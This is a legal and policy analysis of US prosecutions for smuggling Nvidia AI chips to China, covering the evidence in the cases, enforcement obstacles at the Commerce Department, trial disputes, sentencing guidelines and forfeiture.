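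Bank transfers show who provided the money, and people in the Houston network apparently worried about them. In a document on how to respond to BIS, they considered naming a Singapore company as the seller of the detained goods. One objection was that BIS might then obtain that company's records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. The group had no way to change a bank's record of a payment, although it could write a missing contract afterward.

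Those records are most useful when they can be linked to particular goods, as when Fortune Global's $1.5 million matched Hsu's deposit with Lenovo. Earthmade's receipts from Malaysia were much larger but are weaker evidence of a connection to China.

Suppliers are better placed than banks to stop a diversion because they know both the product and the customer's story. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying the Georgia charges show "our due diligence process works well," since the defendants never received its GPUs. That is fair for those orders, but it doesn't apply to sales by server makers and dealers, which is how the buyers in the other US cases seem to have obtained Nvidia hardware.

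The Georgia case also shows that refusing a sale may achieve little by itself. The supplier raised its concerns in January 2024, but prosecutors did not file charges until March 2026. It is unclear whether the supplier or the chipmaker reported the order at the time. If a supplier only declines the sale, the buyer can try another supplier or, as English did, return to the same one with a new customer's name.

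The Wire China reports that Lenovo and Hsu agreed to split their second sale, a $55.6 million order, into three transactions. There are ordinary commercial reasons to split an order, but a reviewer who sees one transaction at a time may miss its full size.

Messages are the best evidence of what defendants knew, and prosecutors cite them in four of the six US cases (ALX, Houston, Georgia and Super Micro). But investigators usually get them late. Agents seized the ALX phones only days before announcing the arrests, when most of the alleged shipments had already gone.

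Messages are also more convincing when other records support them. In Houston, the logistics company gave agents delivery orders with shipping numbers that began with "SD." O'Neill found numbers in that format in the relabeling group's chat, including one for "3 pallets/30 units" that Gong allegedly told the group to use. Prosecutors can use these numbers to connect the chat to the warehouse's shipments without relying only on a worker's memory.

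How cooperating witnesses can help depends partly on when they start cooperating. The Asiacom Americas employee sent agents photographs of the Nvidia boxes and later the shipping document, which helped them stop the shipment of the 85 A100s. Hsu and Sun agreed to cooperate after their shipments had ended, so they are more useful for explaining who did what.

End-use checks have the weakest public record of finding missing chips. The buyer usually knows when inspectors are coming, and in the Super Micro case the brokers allegedly used the advance notice to prepare dummy servers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the warehouse footage that the indictment cites. The footage is strong evidence of deception, but it came from cameras that kept recording when no inspector was there. The check at Megaspeed in June 2025 had not led to charges over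 diverted chips by November 2026.

### Location trackers

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to end up in China. Several of the sources worked in the server trade and said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually in the packaging. They said one 2024 shipment also had trackers inside the servers.

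The evidence from court files is weaker. Reuters found that the affidavit in the ALX case quotes a message warning someone to look carefully for a tracker on a batch of servers. The message suggests that people in the trade took the possibility seriously, but it does not establish that agents had tracked those servers. Fox writes that agents "tracked" the 85 A100s from Virginia to New Jersey but doesn't say how. They could have used a tracking device, followed the truck by car or checked the freight company's records.

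Trackers could help most with the journey from Southeast Asia to China, where US investigators otherwise depend on foreign records and foreign police. Super Micro's auditors could also have used them to check whether the servers had left the warehouse before the count. But a tracker records only its own location, so prosecutors would still have to prove who moved the goods and why. If somebody repacks the servers, as a logistics company allegedly did in the Super Micro case, a tracker in the original packaging stays behind. Even then, BIS could use its last location to identify which warehouse to visit.

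### Paying whistleblowers

Many of the people who handle smuggled servers, such as warehouse workers, freight clerks, compliance staff and data center technicians, did not organize the crime. They may notice something is wrong, but most have little to gain from reporting it. Grunewald argues that BIS should be able to reward them, possibly with a share of the penalty. He points to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information.

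BIS valued the New Jersey goods at $30.3 million, so the maximum civil penalty, twice that value, would be $60.6 million. A whistleblower's share of that penalty would be between about $6 million and $18 million, enough to compensate most people for a lost career.

A reward set as a percentage of a fine is worth nothing if the fine goes unpaid, and some violators may be unable to pay. The US attorney in Houston said that Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources," according to Dennis. Rewards would therefore work better for employees of large server makers, distributors and cloud companies than for people who know about small shell companies. That bias may be acceptable, because an insider at a large supplier could expose a bigger scheme.

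With rewards, BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from bad ones, and a defense lawyer could tell the jury that the main witness stood to make millions from a conviction. Fox's affidavit states that the cooperating witness was not helping for money, and prosecutors could not say that about a paid informant. They could reduce this risk by using the tip to find records and relying on the records at trial.

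### Schemes missing from the case files

These comparisons cover only schemes that were detected. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that the Houston network operated inside the United States, "where law enforcement is much more active." He asked how many others there were. If an operation of that size could run in the United States, routes with less enforcement may well carry more chips.

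The US cases cover only a small part of the estimated trade. In a 2025 report for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Earthmade's alleged sales come to roughly 8,500 GPUs, Janford's completed exports to 400 and Hao Global's first order to 480. Even if all of these reached China in 2024, they would be about 7 percent of the median estimate. This total excludes ALX, whose quantity is unknown, and the Super Micro diversions, because those with announced dates took place in 2025. The CNAS estimate is very uncertain, but if the median is right, most of the smuggling that year has not led to a public US prosecution.

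Purchases made entirely abroad are probably underrepresented among the known cases. The US cases all involve an American company, an American supplier or goods passing through the United States, which gave agents witnesses to interview and records to demand. If a dealer in Asia buys servers built in Asia and sends them to China, the United States may still have jurisdiction, but its agents can't get most of the evidence. The Keelung case became known because Taiwanese prosecutors pursued it under their own law.

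Schemes are also hard to detect when the supplier is complicit. A deceived supplier has emails and false certifications, and a reason to share them with the government, while a complicit one has a reason to keep quiet. The complicit supplier's paperwork may also look better because its own employees prepared it. The Super Micro indictment alleges a similar scheme, except that the defendants also misled the company's compliance team.

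Investigators could also miss buyers with real data centers. A company that installs most of its servers and diverts the rest would still have a building, an electricity bill and machines for an inspector to see. Hidden Chinese ownership of a real customer would be similarly difficult to detect, because the servers would be at the declared location. An empty office or a realty company buying GPUs is much easier to notice, so such buyers may be overrepresented among known cases.

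The case files also overrepresent people who put their plans in writing. Investigators can quote Zheng's instruction not to mention China because he typed it. A group that made the same plan in person would leave less evidence, and prosecutors might decide not to charge it. The many incriminating messages in these cases are therefore weak evidence that smugglers in general are careless.

Prosecutors' choices about what to disclose also distort the public record. Both Houston affidavits state that they leave out much of what the agents know, and the government has good reason to hide an informant, a tracker or an intelligence source that it wants to use again. The record may therefore overstate the role of declarations and bank records, which officials can describe and still use in later cases, and understate the role of secret methods. Trials could correct some of this, because defense lawyers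 can challenge how agents obtained their evidence. But none of the six US cases is known to have gone to trial by early December 2026, and guilty pleas usually leave those questions unanswered.

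## Obstacles between an investigation and a conviction

Some delay in bringing chip smuggling cases to trial is normal because they involve foreign records and thousands of messages. But an investigation can also end without charges, and some problems that arise after charges are filed have little to do with whether the chips went to China.

### Money and staff at BIS

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2024, which had to pay for licensing, rule writing and enforcement for every controlled product, including machine tools and satellite parts. One BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Dennis contrasts the sums in the chip cases with an agency that runs "on a fraction of the money." The Super Micro servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times BIS's annual budget, although the value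 of the goods is a poor guide to how many agents a case needs.

The Justice Department credits the Houston investigation to BIS's Dallas field office, Homeland Security Investigations in Dallas, and the FBI's New York and Washington offices. In the first half of 2025, agents stopped a delivery in Atlanta, worked undercover in a New Jersey warehouse and handled a witness in Virginia. A field office could hardly do this much work on several smuggling networks at once.

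The FBI and Homeland Security can lend agents, but they can't replace BIS's licensing staff, who have to confirm that a product needed a license and that nobody had one. Prosecutors also face a deadline for obtaining an indictment, generally five years from an ECRA violation. They could charge someone over a November 2023 shipment as late as November 2028, but warehouse footage and deleted messages may be unrecoverable long before then.

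### The alleged interference at Commerce

Former officials say BIS's own leadership was also an obstacle. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (December 3, 2026) reported that investigators had turned to the FBI because of interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others in 2025. One former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce." Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped.

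CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) makes a more specific allegation, that investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, after Nvidia's lawyer called him. Commerce has not said who gave that instruction. An agency might centralize contact with a large company for ordinary reasons, and the order of events does not prove that the call caused the restriction. But Nvidia's records could help agents trace chips, so the restriction, whatever its purpose, could have slowed an investigation.

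Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the controls. The department disputes this. It told reporters that export penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that authorities had charged more than 300 people and five corporations, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026).

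Those figures are a response to Mast and only weak evidence against what CBS's sources said. They cover export violations of every kind, and one large settlement can make up most of a year's penalties. A fine in 2025 may also come from an investigation that began years earlier. The six chip cases together have only 16 individual defendants.

The accusers' account also has weaknesses. Former officials may have grievances, and a supervisor can have good reasons to close a weak case. BIS agents swore out both Houston complaints in late 2025, so any obstruction did not stop all investigations. The best evidence would be internal records of which cases managers closed or delayed, and why. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

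If agents did take their cases to the FBI, they could save some prosecutions, since the FBI can investigate ECRA crimes. This would help civil enforcement less, because only BIS can impose a civil penalty under the EAR. A case that stalls at BIS may end without a civil penalty even if the evidence falls just short of proving a crime.

### Suspects in China and Taiwan

Many of the instructions in the Houston case allegedly came from people in Shenzhen and Beijing. Prosecutors have not publicly charged any of these people. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and it suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Chinese law also bars the government from extraditing its own citizens.

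Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its law generally forbids handing over Taiwanese citizens. Steven Chang, the former Super Micro manager, lives there and remains at large, according to EconoTimes. If he is a Taiwanese citizen, he can probably avoid an American trial by staying in Taiwan. Taiwan could prosecute him, but only under its own law, which has much lower maximum sentences.

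Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand have extradition treaties with the United States. A country normally extradites a suspect only if the conduct would also be a crime under its own law. Violating the EAR is not a crime in Singapore, so a request that relied only on a missing American license could fail. Prosecutors would do better to base the request on lies to the manufacturer, which Singapore treats as fraud.

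Prosecutors can also wait for a suspect to travel, and often keep charges sealed for that reason. The three Chinese dealers in the Connecticut military chip case flew to the United States to meet their supplier. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, in 2018 and sent him to Ohio, where a jury convicted him of trying to steal aviation technology. But an arrest in a friendly country does not guarantee a trial. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, the same year, but she fought extradition for almost three years and then went home under an agreement with prosecutors.

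The organizers' absence also complicates the prosecution of people who do stand trial. A defendant can blame someone in Shenzhen, and prosecutors cannot offer that person a deal to testify. Chinese law also forbids people in China to give evidence to foreign prosecutors without government approval. Evidence is easier to get from Taiwan, because a 2002 agreement lets American prosecutors request records and testimony there. They may be able to get Chang's bank records and statements from his former colleagues even if they never get custody of him.

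### Proving that the defendant knew it was illegal

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that a person generally acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law forbids it. Courts have applied the same idea to export crimes, so prosecutors can prove willfulness without showing that a defendant had read the EAR.

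In the Georgia case, Stanley Yi Zheng warned of an "embargo" violation in a text message, Fortune (2026) reports. The chip rules are a license requirement, not an embargo, but his mistake would not matter under *Bryan*, which helps prosecutors. If Zheng wrote the message seriously, he believed the plan was illegal.

Few defendants say plainly what they knew, and knowledge is harder to prove when the goods first went to a country where no license was required. Suppose a reseller in Los Angeles ships servers to Kuala Lumpur, gets paid from Hong Kong and asks no questions. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, which regulators can infer from conscious disregard of the facts. BIS could therefore argue that the reseller knew the servers were going on to China. To convict him of a crime, a jury would also have to find that he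 knew the sale was unlawful.

Prosecutors can ask the judge to instruct the jury on deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court described this as believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A reseller who tells a customer to leave its location out of emails would fit that description well, whereas one who merely fails to ask where the customer is might not. The instruction can allow the jury to find that the reseller knew the destination. Prosecutors would still need other evidence, such as a signed export certification, that the reseller knew the law forbade the export.

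Prosecutors may struggle to prove that a defendant who handled only one step joined a conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that selling sugar and yeast to people who turn out to be illegal distillers does not make the seller a member of their conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than a normal practice could use. The Court reasoned that a seller of restricted goods has more reason than a seller of sugar to recognize an illegal purpose. Data-center GPUs fall between the two, since anyone in the United States may buy them but their export is restricted. Brian Raymond, the Alabama dealer in the Tampa case, could cite *Falcone*, while prosecutors would cite *Direct Sales*. Prosecutors could also rely on ECRA's ban on knowingly selling goods for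 an illegal export, which does not require a conspiracy.

The case against someone who relabeled chips depends mostly on whether he knew the purpose of the labels. A conspirator must know the basic aim of the plan, though not everyone involved, so a hired worker such as Engineer-1 in the Houston case is harder to convict than the organizers.

Benlin Yuan's lawyers can also argue that the export was already impossible when he joined the conspiracy. Fox says he joined on May 21, 2025, after agents had secretly taken the New Jersey GPUs. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Jimenez Recio* (2003), in which police had seized a truckload of drugs and used the truck as bait, and the defendants came to collect it. The Court held that a conspiracy does not end just because the government has made its goal impossible. Yuan can still deny that he agreed to an illegal export,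 but the earlier seizure of the GPUs is not a defense by itself.

### The dispute over White House records

Yuan and Fanyue Gong were due to stand trial together on June 15, 2026. Earlier that month, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defense unpublished presidential materials on the decision to allow some H200 sales to China. He had already indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax.

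One defendant's lawyers had asked for the records, arguing that President Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. Prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favorable to the defendant and important to the outcome, including evidence held by agencies working with them on the case. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the White House belonged to the prosecution team.

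The defense argued that it did because Trump exercises unusually close control over the Justice Department. Hoyt went further, writing of a president and the department that "together they represent the arm or branch of the government that prosecutes," whatever their relationship. On that reasoning, prosecutors in any federal case might have to search White House files, including "any and all statements published or unpublished" related to enforcement of the law in question. Hoyt did not clearly specify in the order which documents he wanted.

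The Justice Department asked him to reconsider because the communications were privileged. That objection was serious but not certain to succeed. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for presidential communications but still ordered the President to produce tapes for a criminal trial, because prosecutors had shown a specific need for them. The defense request was weaker on relevance, since private White House discussions could not have affected what Yuan or Gong believed unless somebody had told them about the discussions.

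Late on June 15, Hoyt reversed himself. In one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he found that prosecutors had met their disclosure obligations without the records, Bloomberg Law reported. That removed the threat of dismissal, at least for now. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that Trump's public involvement in prosecutions could still cause trouble. Defense lawyers in other cases can make the same request, and another judge might grant a narrower version of it.

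### Whether the policy change affects guilt

All of the conduct in the complaints predates the H200 decision. The Justice Department's (2025) charging document against Yuan is dated November 28, 2025, ten days before Trump announced the new policy.

A later change in policy does not normally excuse an earlier violation. The closest precedent is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which prosecutors accused the company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia despite a presidential ban. The President had since revoked the ban, but the Supreme Court held that the prosecution could continue. The main counterexample is *United States v. Chambers* (1934), which ended pending Prohibition prosecutions after the Twenty-first Amendment removed the government's power to enforce those laws. The government has not lost its power to enforce the chip controls. Exporters still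 need a license for an H200, and nobody obtained one for the New Jersey goods.

The defense has a better argument about motive and fairness. Jurors may wonder how dangerous an H200 chip can be if the government now lets some of them go to China. Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was sending "mixed messages" about the importance of the controls. A jury could acquit because of such doubts even if the judge told it to apply the law as it stood in 2025, and prosecutors cannot appeal a jury's acquittal.

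Cannon suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain that Trump's comments did not change the policy in force at the time. Prosecutors could also ask the judge to exclude evidence of later policy, arguing that it would confuse the jury. If the judge refused, the officer could explain that GPUs shipped under false "adapter" labels would not meet the new rule's conditions either.

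The argument is weaker still for Gong, whose smuggling charge can rest on false paperwork alone. It would also help Wally Liaw less in New York, where the indictment includes B200s, which are too powerful to qualify for the relaxed policy.

### An unidentified ruling on key evidence

EconoTimes reported on December 1, 2026, that there had been "one decision excluding key evidence" across five US chip prosecutions. It did not identify the case, the court or the grounds, so the effect of the ruling is unknown. The ruling could plausibly be from the Houston case, which came close to trial, when judges often settle disputes over evidence, but that is a guess. Hoyt's June order is a separate matter because it concerned what prosecutors had to show the defense, not what the jury could hear.

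The grounds would determine how much damage the ruling did. These are the most likely ones in a case built on messages and foreign witnesses:

| Possible ground | What the jury would not hear | How prosecutors could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Agents searched a phone unlawfully | Messages from that phone, in the case against the person whose rights the search violated | Use another participant's copy of the same chat |
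| A statement is hearsay | An absent person's account, such as an admission to a foreign official | Call the speaker, or show that an exception applies |
| The defense could not question a translator | The English version of foreign-language messages | Call the translator and introduce the original messages |

If a judge excludes evidence before trial, prosecutors can appeal the ruling under section 3731 of the federal criminal code. They must certify that the evidence is substantial proof of an important fact and that they are not appealing to cause delay. The appeal can hold up the trial for many months. If prosecutors go to trial without the evidence and the jury acquits, they cannot retry the defendant on the same charges.

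### When translators do not testify

Two months before the Houston trial date, Hoyt issued a ruling in a bribery case that could matter a good deal for chip smuggling prosecutions. In December 2025, a Houston jury convicted Ramón Rovirosa, a Mexican businessman, under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. He had allegedly helped pay at least $150,000 to officials at Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, and one of its subsidiaries, for contracts worth about $2.5 million. On April 14, 2026, Hoyt set aside the verdict and acquitted him.

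The evidence was mostly WhatsApp messages and other communications in Spanish, which prosecutors presented in certified English translations. The law firm Sidley's *Back Before the Fifth Circuit* explains that Hoyt considered the translations "testimonial," meaning roughly that the translators had made statements for use as evidence. The Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, so Hoyt held that Rovirosa should have been able to question the translators. Without the translations, he found too little evidence to support the convictions.

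In place of the translators, prosecutors had called an agent who had reviewed the translations to testify and answer questions about them. According to Willkie's *Federal judge in Texas overturns conviction of defendant charged with FCPA violations* (2026), Hoyt called translation both an "art" and a "science" and decided that only testimony from the translators themselves would suffice. He also faulted prosecutors for never introducing the original Spanish messages, which the jury had asked to see during its deliberations.

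Supreme Court cases about laboratory reports lend some support to Hoyt's reasoning. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that prosecutors could not introduce one analyst's certified blood-alcohol report through the testimony of another who had not done the test. The agent in Rovirosa's case was in a somewhat similar position. But a translation differs from a lab result because the defense can have its own translator check it against the original. The translator also only conveys a message that came from the defendant or an alleged accomplice.

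Federal appeals courts have split on the related issue of whether a defendant may question an interpreter who translated a police interview. In *United States v. Orm Hieng* (2012), the court that covers California treated an accurate interpreter's words as the speaker's own. In *United States v. Charles* (2013), the court that covers Florida and Georgia recognized a right to confront the interpreter. Neither case settles how to handle translated chat messages, but the split suggests that the rule could differ between the Los Angeles and Tampa prosecutions.

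The government filed a notice of appeal in the Rovirosa case on May 8, 2026. It argues that Hoyt abused his authority, according to MLex's *Judge improperly threw out businessman’s bribery conviction, US says in appeal*. Rovirosa's lawyers reply that the acquittal is final because the Constitution forbids trying someone twice for the same crime. On that point, the government is helped by the fact that Hoyt ruled after the jury had found Rovirosa guilty. In *United States v. Wilson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the government can appeal when a judge overturns a guilty verdict, since a reversal can restore the verdict without a second trial. If Hoyt had acquitted Rovirosa before the jury decided, the government probably could not have appealed.

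The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, has reversed Hoyt before. In a bribery case involving Venezuela's state oil company, he dismissed the charges partly because he thought the law did not cover the defendants' conduct abroad, and the appeals court reinstated them. He then permanently dismissed one defendant's indictment because of delay. The appeals court agreed that prosecutors had violated the Speedy Trial Act but reversed the decision to bar new charges. These rulings make another reversal plausible, but they are weak evidence of how the court would rule on the translation question, which neither appeal involved.

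Much of the evidence in the Houston chip case is in Chinese, and small differences in wording could matter. For example, a jury's interpretation of Yuan's warning about the dates in the cover story could depend on his tone, so the defense would have good reason to ask a translator about other possible translations.

Prosecutors can mostly solve the translation problem by preparing. They can introduce the original messages next to the English, call the translators to testify, and give the defense time to propose corrections. The undercover agent can describe conversations he took part in, and Engineer-1 or the witness from Asiacom Americas could explain messages they received. This takes the most work when several translators have divided up thousands of messages. It would take much less in the Georgia case, where the most damaging texts were in English.

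### Trial dates

| Defendants | Latest known schedule |
|---|---|
| Yuan and Gong, Houston | No new trial date known since the June 2026 postponement |
| Liaw, New York | Trial moved to March 2027; now due in court on May 3, 2027 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, Georgia | Prosecutors had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges; no trial date known |
| Lui, Los Angeles | Arraignment due October 2, 2026; no trial date known |

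Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), so he will have waited at least eleven months for a trial even if the March date holds. Federal law generally requires a trial to start within 70 days of the indictment or the defendant's first court appearance, whichever is later. Judges can exclude time for pending motions, complex evidence or a lawyer's need to prepare, so these cases can lawfully take much longer. But prosecutors in Houston have particular reason to make sure the record justifies each postponement, because Hoyt has already dismissed one indictment over delay.

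## Sentences, fines and forfeitures compared with smuggling profits

By early December 2026, the only publicly known prison sentence in an American AI chip smuggling case was a year and a day. On June 12, 2026, a federal court in California imposed it on a Chinese national who had conspired to export the chips to China, Clough reported. The unidentified judgments that EconoTimes mentions may include other prison sentences. No fine or final forfeiture order against an individual is publicly known.

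| Defendant | Conviction | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese national, Los Angeles | Guilty plea to conspiracy | One year and one day in prison |
| Alan Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | Guilty pleas, October 2025 | None known; Hsu's sentencing was set for February 18, 2026 |
| Willy Sun, New York | Guilty plea to four counts, October 2026 | Sentencing set for September 8, 2027 |

The court may have postponed Hsu's sentencing until he can testify against Gong and Yuan, whose trial has no new date.

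### What a year and a day amounts to

*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles on January 16. The defendant is probably one of the two people arrested in the ALX case. The chips were worth "tens of millions of dollars," the same value the Department of Justice gave for ALX's exports.

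The extra day can shorten the time in prison, because federal prisoners can earn up to 54 days off per year for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than one year. A sentence of 366 days can end after about 312 days, or a little over ten months. If this defendant had been in custody since the ALX arrests in early August 2025, the sentence would have been almost over when the judge announced it.

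Peter Zuccarelli, the Texan who exported radiation-hardened chips, received a 46-month prison sentence for a scheme worth about $1.5 million. His sentence was nearly four times as long for less than a tenth of the value, although his customers were in the Chinese and Russian space programs.

Recent sentences for other export crimes are mostly longer too. Sanjay Kaushik received 30 months for conspiring to send aviation parts to Russia, according to the Department of Justice's *Delhi, India Man Sentenced for Conspiring to Illegally Export Aviation Components*. Bence Horvath received 31 months after pleading guilty to a conspiracy involving radios for Russian government users, according to the department's *Hungarian-Spanish Citizen Sentenced in Scheme to Export U.S. Military-Grade Radios*. A judge in Austin sentenced a Bulgarian named Dimitrov to the 38 months he had already spent in custody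 (Department of Justice, 2026).

The longest of these prison terms followed a trial. A Houston jury convicted Hassan Al Gharawi of conspiring to export guns illegally, and he got 63 months and a $5,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms*. Judges may consider military goods and guns more dangerous than GPUs, so these cases are only a rough guide to the sentences Hsu or Sun can expect.

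### From offense level to months

Judges start with section 2M5.1 of the federal sentencing guidelines for evasion of export controls, and generally also for smuggling convictions when the goods were export-controlled. Its two starting offense levels, as in Shih's case, are 26 for evading "national security controls" and usually 14 otherwise.

Both numbers appear in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2001 Federal Sentencing Guideline Manual* and *2013 Guidelines Manual*, and they were still there when a federal appeals court quoted the section in October 2024 (*United States of America v. Yi-Chi Shih*, FindLaw). Judges use the manual in force on the day of sentencing unless it is harsher than the one in force at the time of the crime, so a later amendment could lower the range for today's defendants but not raise it.

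The judge then adjusts the level. A guilty plea usually takes off two levels, and a third if the starting level was 16 or higher and the defendant pleaded early enough to save prosecutors from preparing for trial. Since November 2023, most defendants with no criminal history have also received a two-level reduction. Organizers of a group don't qualify for that reduction, and leading a scheme with five or more participants adds four levels.

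| Stage, with no criminal history | Starting from level 26 | Starting from level 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 63–78 months | 15–21 months |
| After an early guilty plea | 46–57 months | 10–16 months |
| After the further reduction for a clean record | 37–46 months | 6–12 months |

The organizer of a large scheme who pleads guilty would start at offense level 26, rise to 30 for the organizing role, and drop to 27 for the plea, for a range of 70 to 87 months. An organizer convicted at trial would stay at 30, as Shih did, with a range of 97 to 120 months.

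Cooperation can matter more than any of these adjustments. If prosecutors tell the judge that a defendant gave substantial help, the judge can go below the range by any amount, even to probation, because the export and smuggling laws set no minimum sentence. Hsu could get a reduced sentence this way, according to Covering Katy News. Judges can also reduce a sentence later if the defendant keeps helping. They generally cannot reduce a sentence for cooperation unless prosecutors ask.

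The statutory maximum still caps the result, at 60 months for a plea to a single section 371 conspiracy.

A sentence of a year and a day could have come from either column of the table. It falls within the range for an early plea starting from level 14. It is 34 months below the bottom of the range for an early plea starting from level 26, but cooperation could explain that gap. Zuccarelli's sentence of 46 months is exactly the bottom of that second range.

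### Is regional stability a national security control?

Shih received a base offense level of 26 because BIS listed national security among its reasons for controlling his chips. For 3A090 and 4A090, the main AI chip codes, BIS lists regional stability and anti-terrorism instead.

A defense lawyer could use the reasoning that defeated Shih to argue that if BIS's list is decisive when it includes national security, it should also be decisive when it does not. The court's summary of the regulations gives regional stability and national security as separate reasons.

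Prosecutors can point out that Section 2M5.1 does not define "national security controls" or mention BIS's labels, and that BIS's stated reasons for the 2022 chip rule were largely military. The court in Shih's case also deferred to the executive branch about which exports threaten national security, and it cited an earlier decision that applied level 26 to thermal imaging cameras. Prosecutors will probably win this argument, but Shih's appeal did not resolve it.

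How the chips are packaged could affect the answer. BIS does list national security as a reason for controlling products under 5A002, the encryption code that covers the Super Micro servers in the Houston investigation. Someone who smuggled eight A100s inside one of those servers would have little chance of getting level 14, while someone who smuggled the same eight on a bare baseboard could at least argue for it. This difference is odd because the GPUs would do the same work in China.

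### The same level for $10 million and $160 million

The starting offense level does not depend on the value of the goods. Hsu's first order, 60 baseboards for $10.8 million, would start at level 26, and so would the full $160 million attributed to him. After an early guilty plea, the sentencing range would begin at 46 months in either case, which is about 4.3 months in prison per million dollars for the first order and about 0.3 months per million for the full amount.

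Fraud sentences, by contrast, rise with the amount stolen. Under the 2015 version of the fraud table, a person who stole $10.8 million by wire fraud would start at level 27, and one who stole $160 million would start at level 33, which has a range of 135 to 168 months.

Judges can still consider the size of a smuggling operation. The 2001 manual's commentary let them weigh the "volume of commerce," the amount of planning, the threat to US security and whether there were several violations when choosing a sentence within the range. But at level 26 the range is only 15 months wide, so a judge who wanted to punish a $160 million scheme much more severely would have to go above that range and explain why.

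The flat starting level can also be too harsh for small cases. In *U.S. Sentencing Guidelines and Export Control Laws*, Mackintosh and Voorhees object to applying section 2M5.1 to minor transactions with embargoed countries, which they consider far less serious than threats to national security or support for terrorism. Similarly, someone who mailed a single restricted GPU to Shenzhen could start at the same level as someone who sent a thousand servers.

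Value matters more if a defendant is convicted of money laundering. For someone who laundered the money without taking part in the smuggling, the offense level depends on the amount laundered. At $10.8 million, that person would start at level 28 under the 2015 table and go up to 30 if convicted under section 1956. A smuggler also convicted under that section would start at 26 and go up to 28, so the launderer could face a longer sentencing range than the smuggler.

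### Forfeiture and fines

When agents seize GPUs, the government holds them but becomes their owner only through forfeiture, usually by court order. The $50 million in the Houston case is the amount seized. Freezing an account, as with two of Sun's in New York, keeps the money available while the case continues.

A court can order forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence. The government can also bring a civil case against the goods themselves. There it has to prove only that the goods were more likely than not involved in an illegal export, so it could keep the New Jersey GPUs even if a jury acquitted Gong and Yuan. Other people can claim the property, and an innocent owner, such as a customer who paid for GPUs without knowing of the scheme, may get it back.

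Forfeiture also covers proceeds. In Tampa, a court sentenced Gregory Muñoz to 18 months in prison for helping to obtain laboratory products by fraud for illegal export to China, and ordered him to forfeit the $100,000 he had made, according to the Department of Justice's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*. If the money is gone, the court can order the defendant to pay the same amount, or it can take other property instead.

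Prosecutors and defendants can dispute how much money counts as proceeds. Suppose a smuggler buys Hsu's 60 baseboards for $10.8 million and sells them in China for $16.2 million. Under the forfeiture law that covers smuggling, proceeds of illegal goods or activities include everything the seller received, here $16.2 million. For lawful goods sold in an illegal manner, the seller can deduct direct costs, which leaves $5.4 million. A defendant would argue for the second rule because anyone may buy and own an H100 in the United States. Prosecutors would argue for the first because the crime is the unlicensed export, which nobody could carry out lawfully.

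Courts have also limited how much each participant must forfeit. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), a drug case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant did not have to forfeit money that only his co-conspirator had received. If the same rule applies to export cases, a warehouse worker who covered Nvidia labels for a few hundred dollars would forfeit that pay but not the price of the GPUs.

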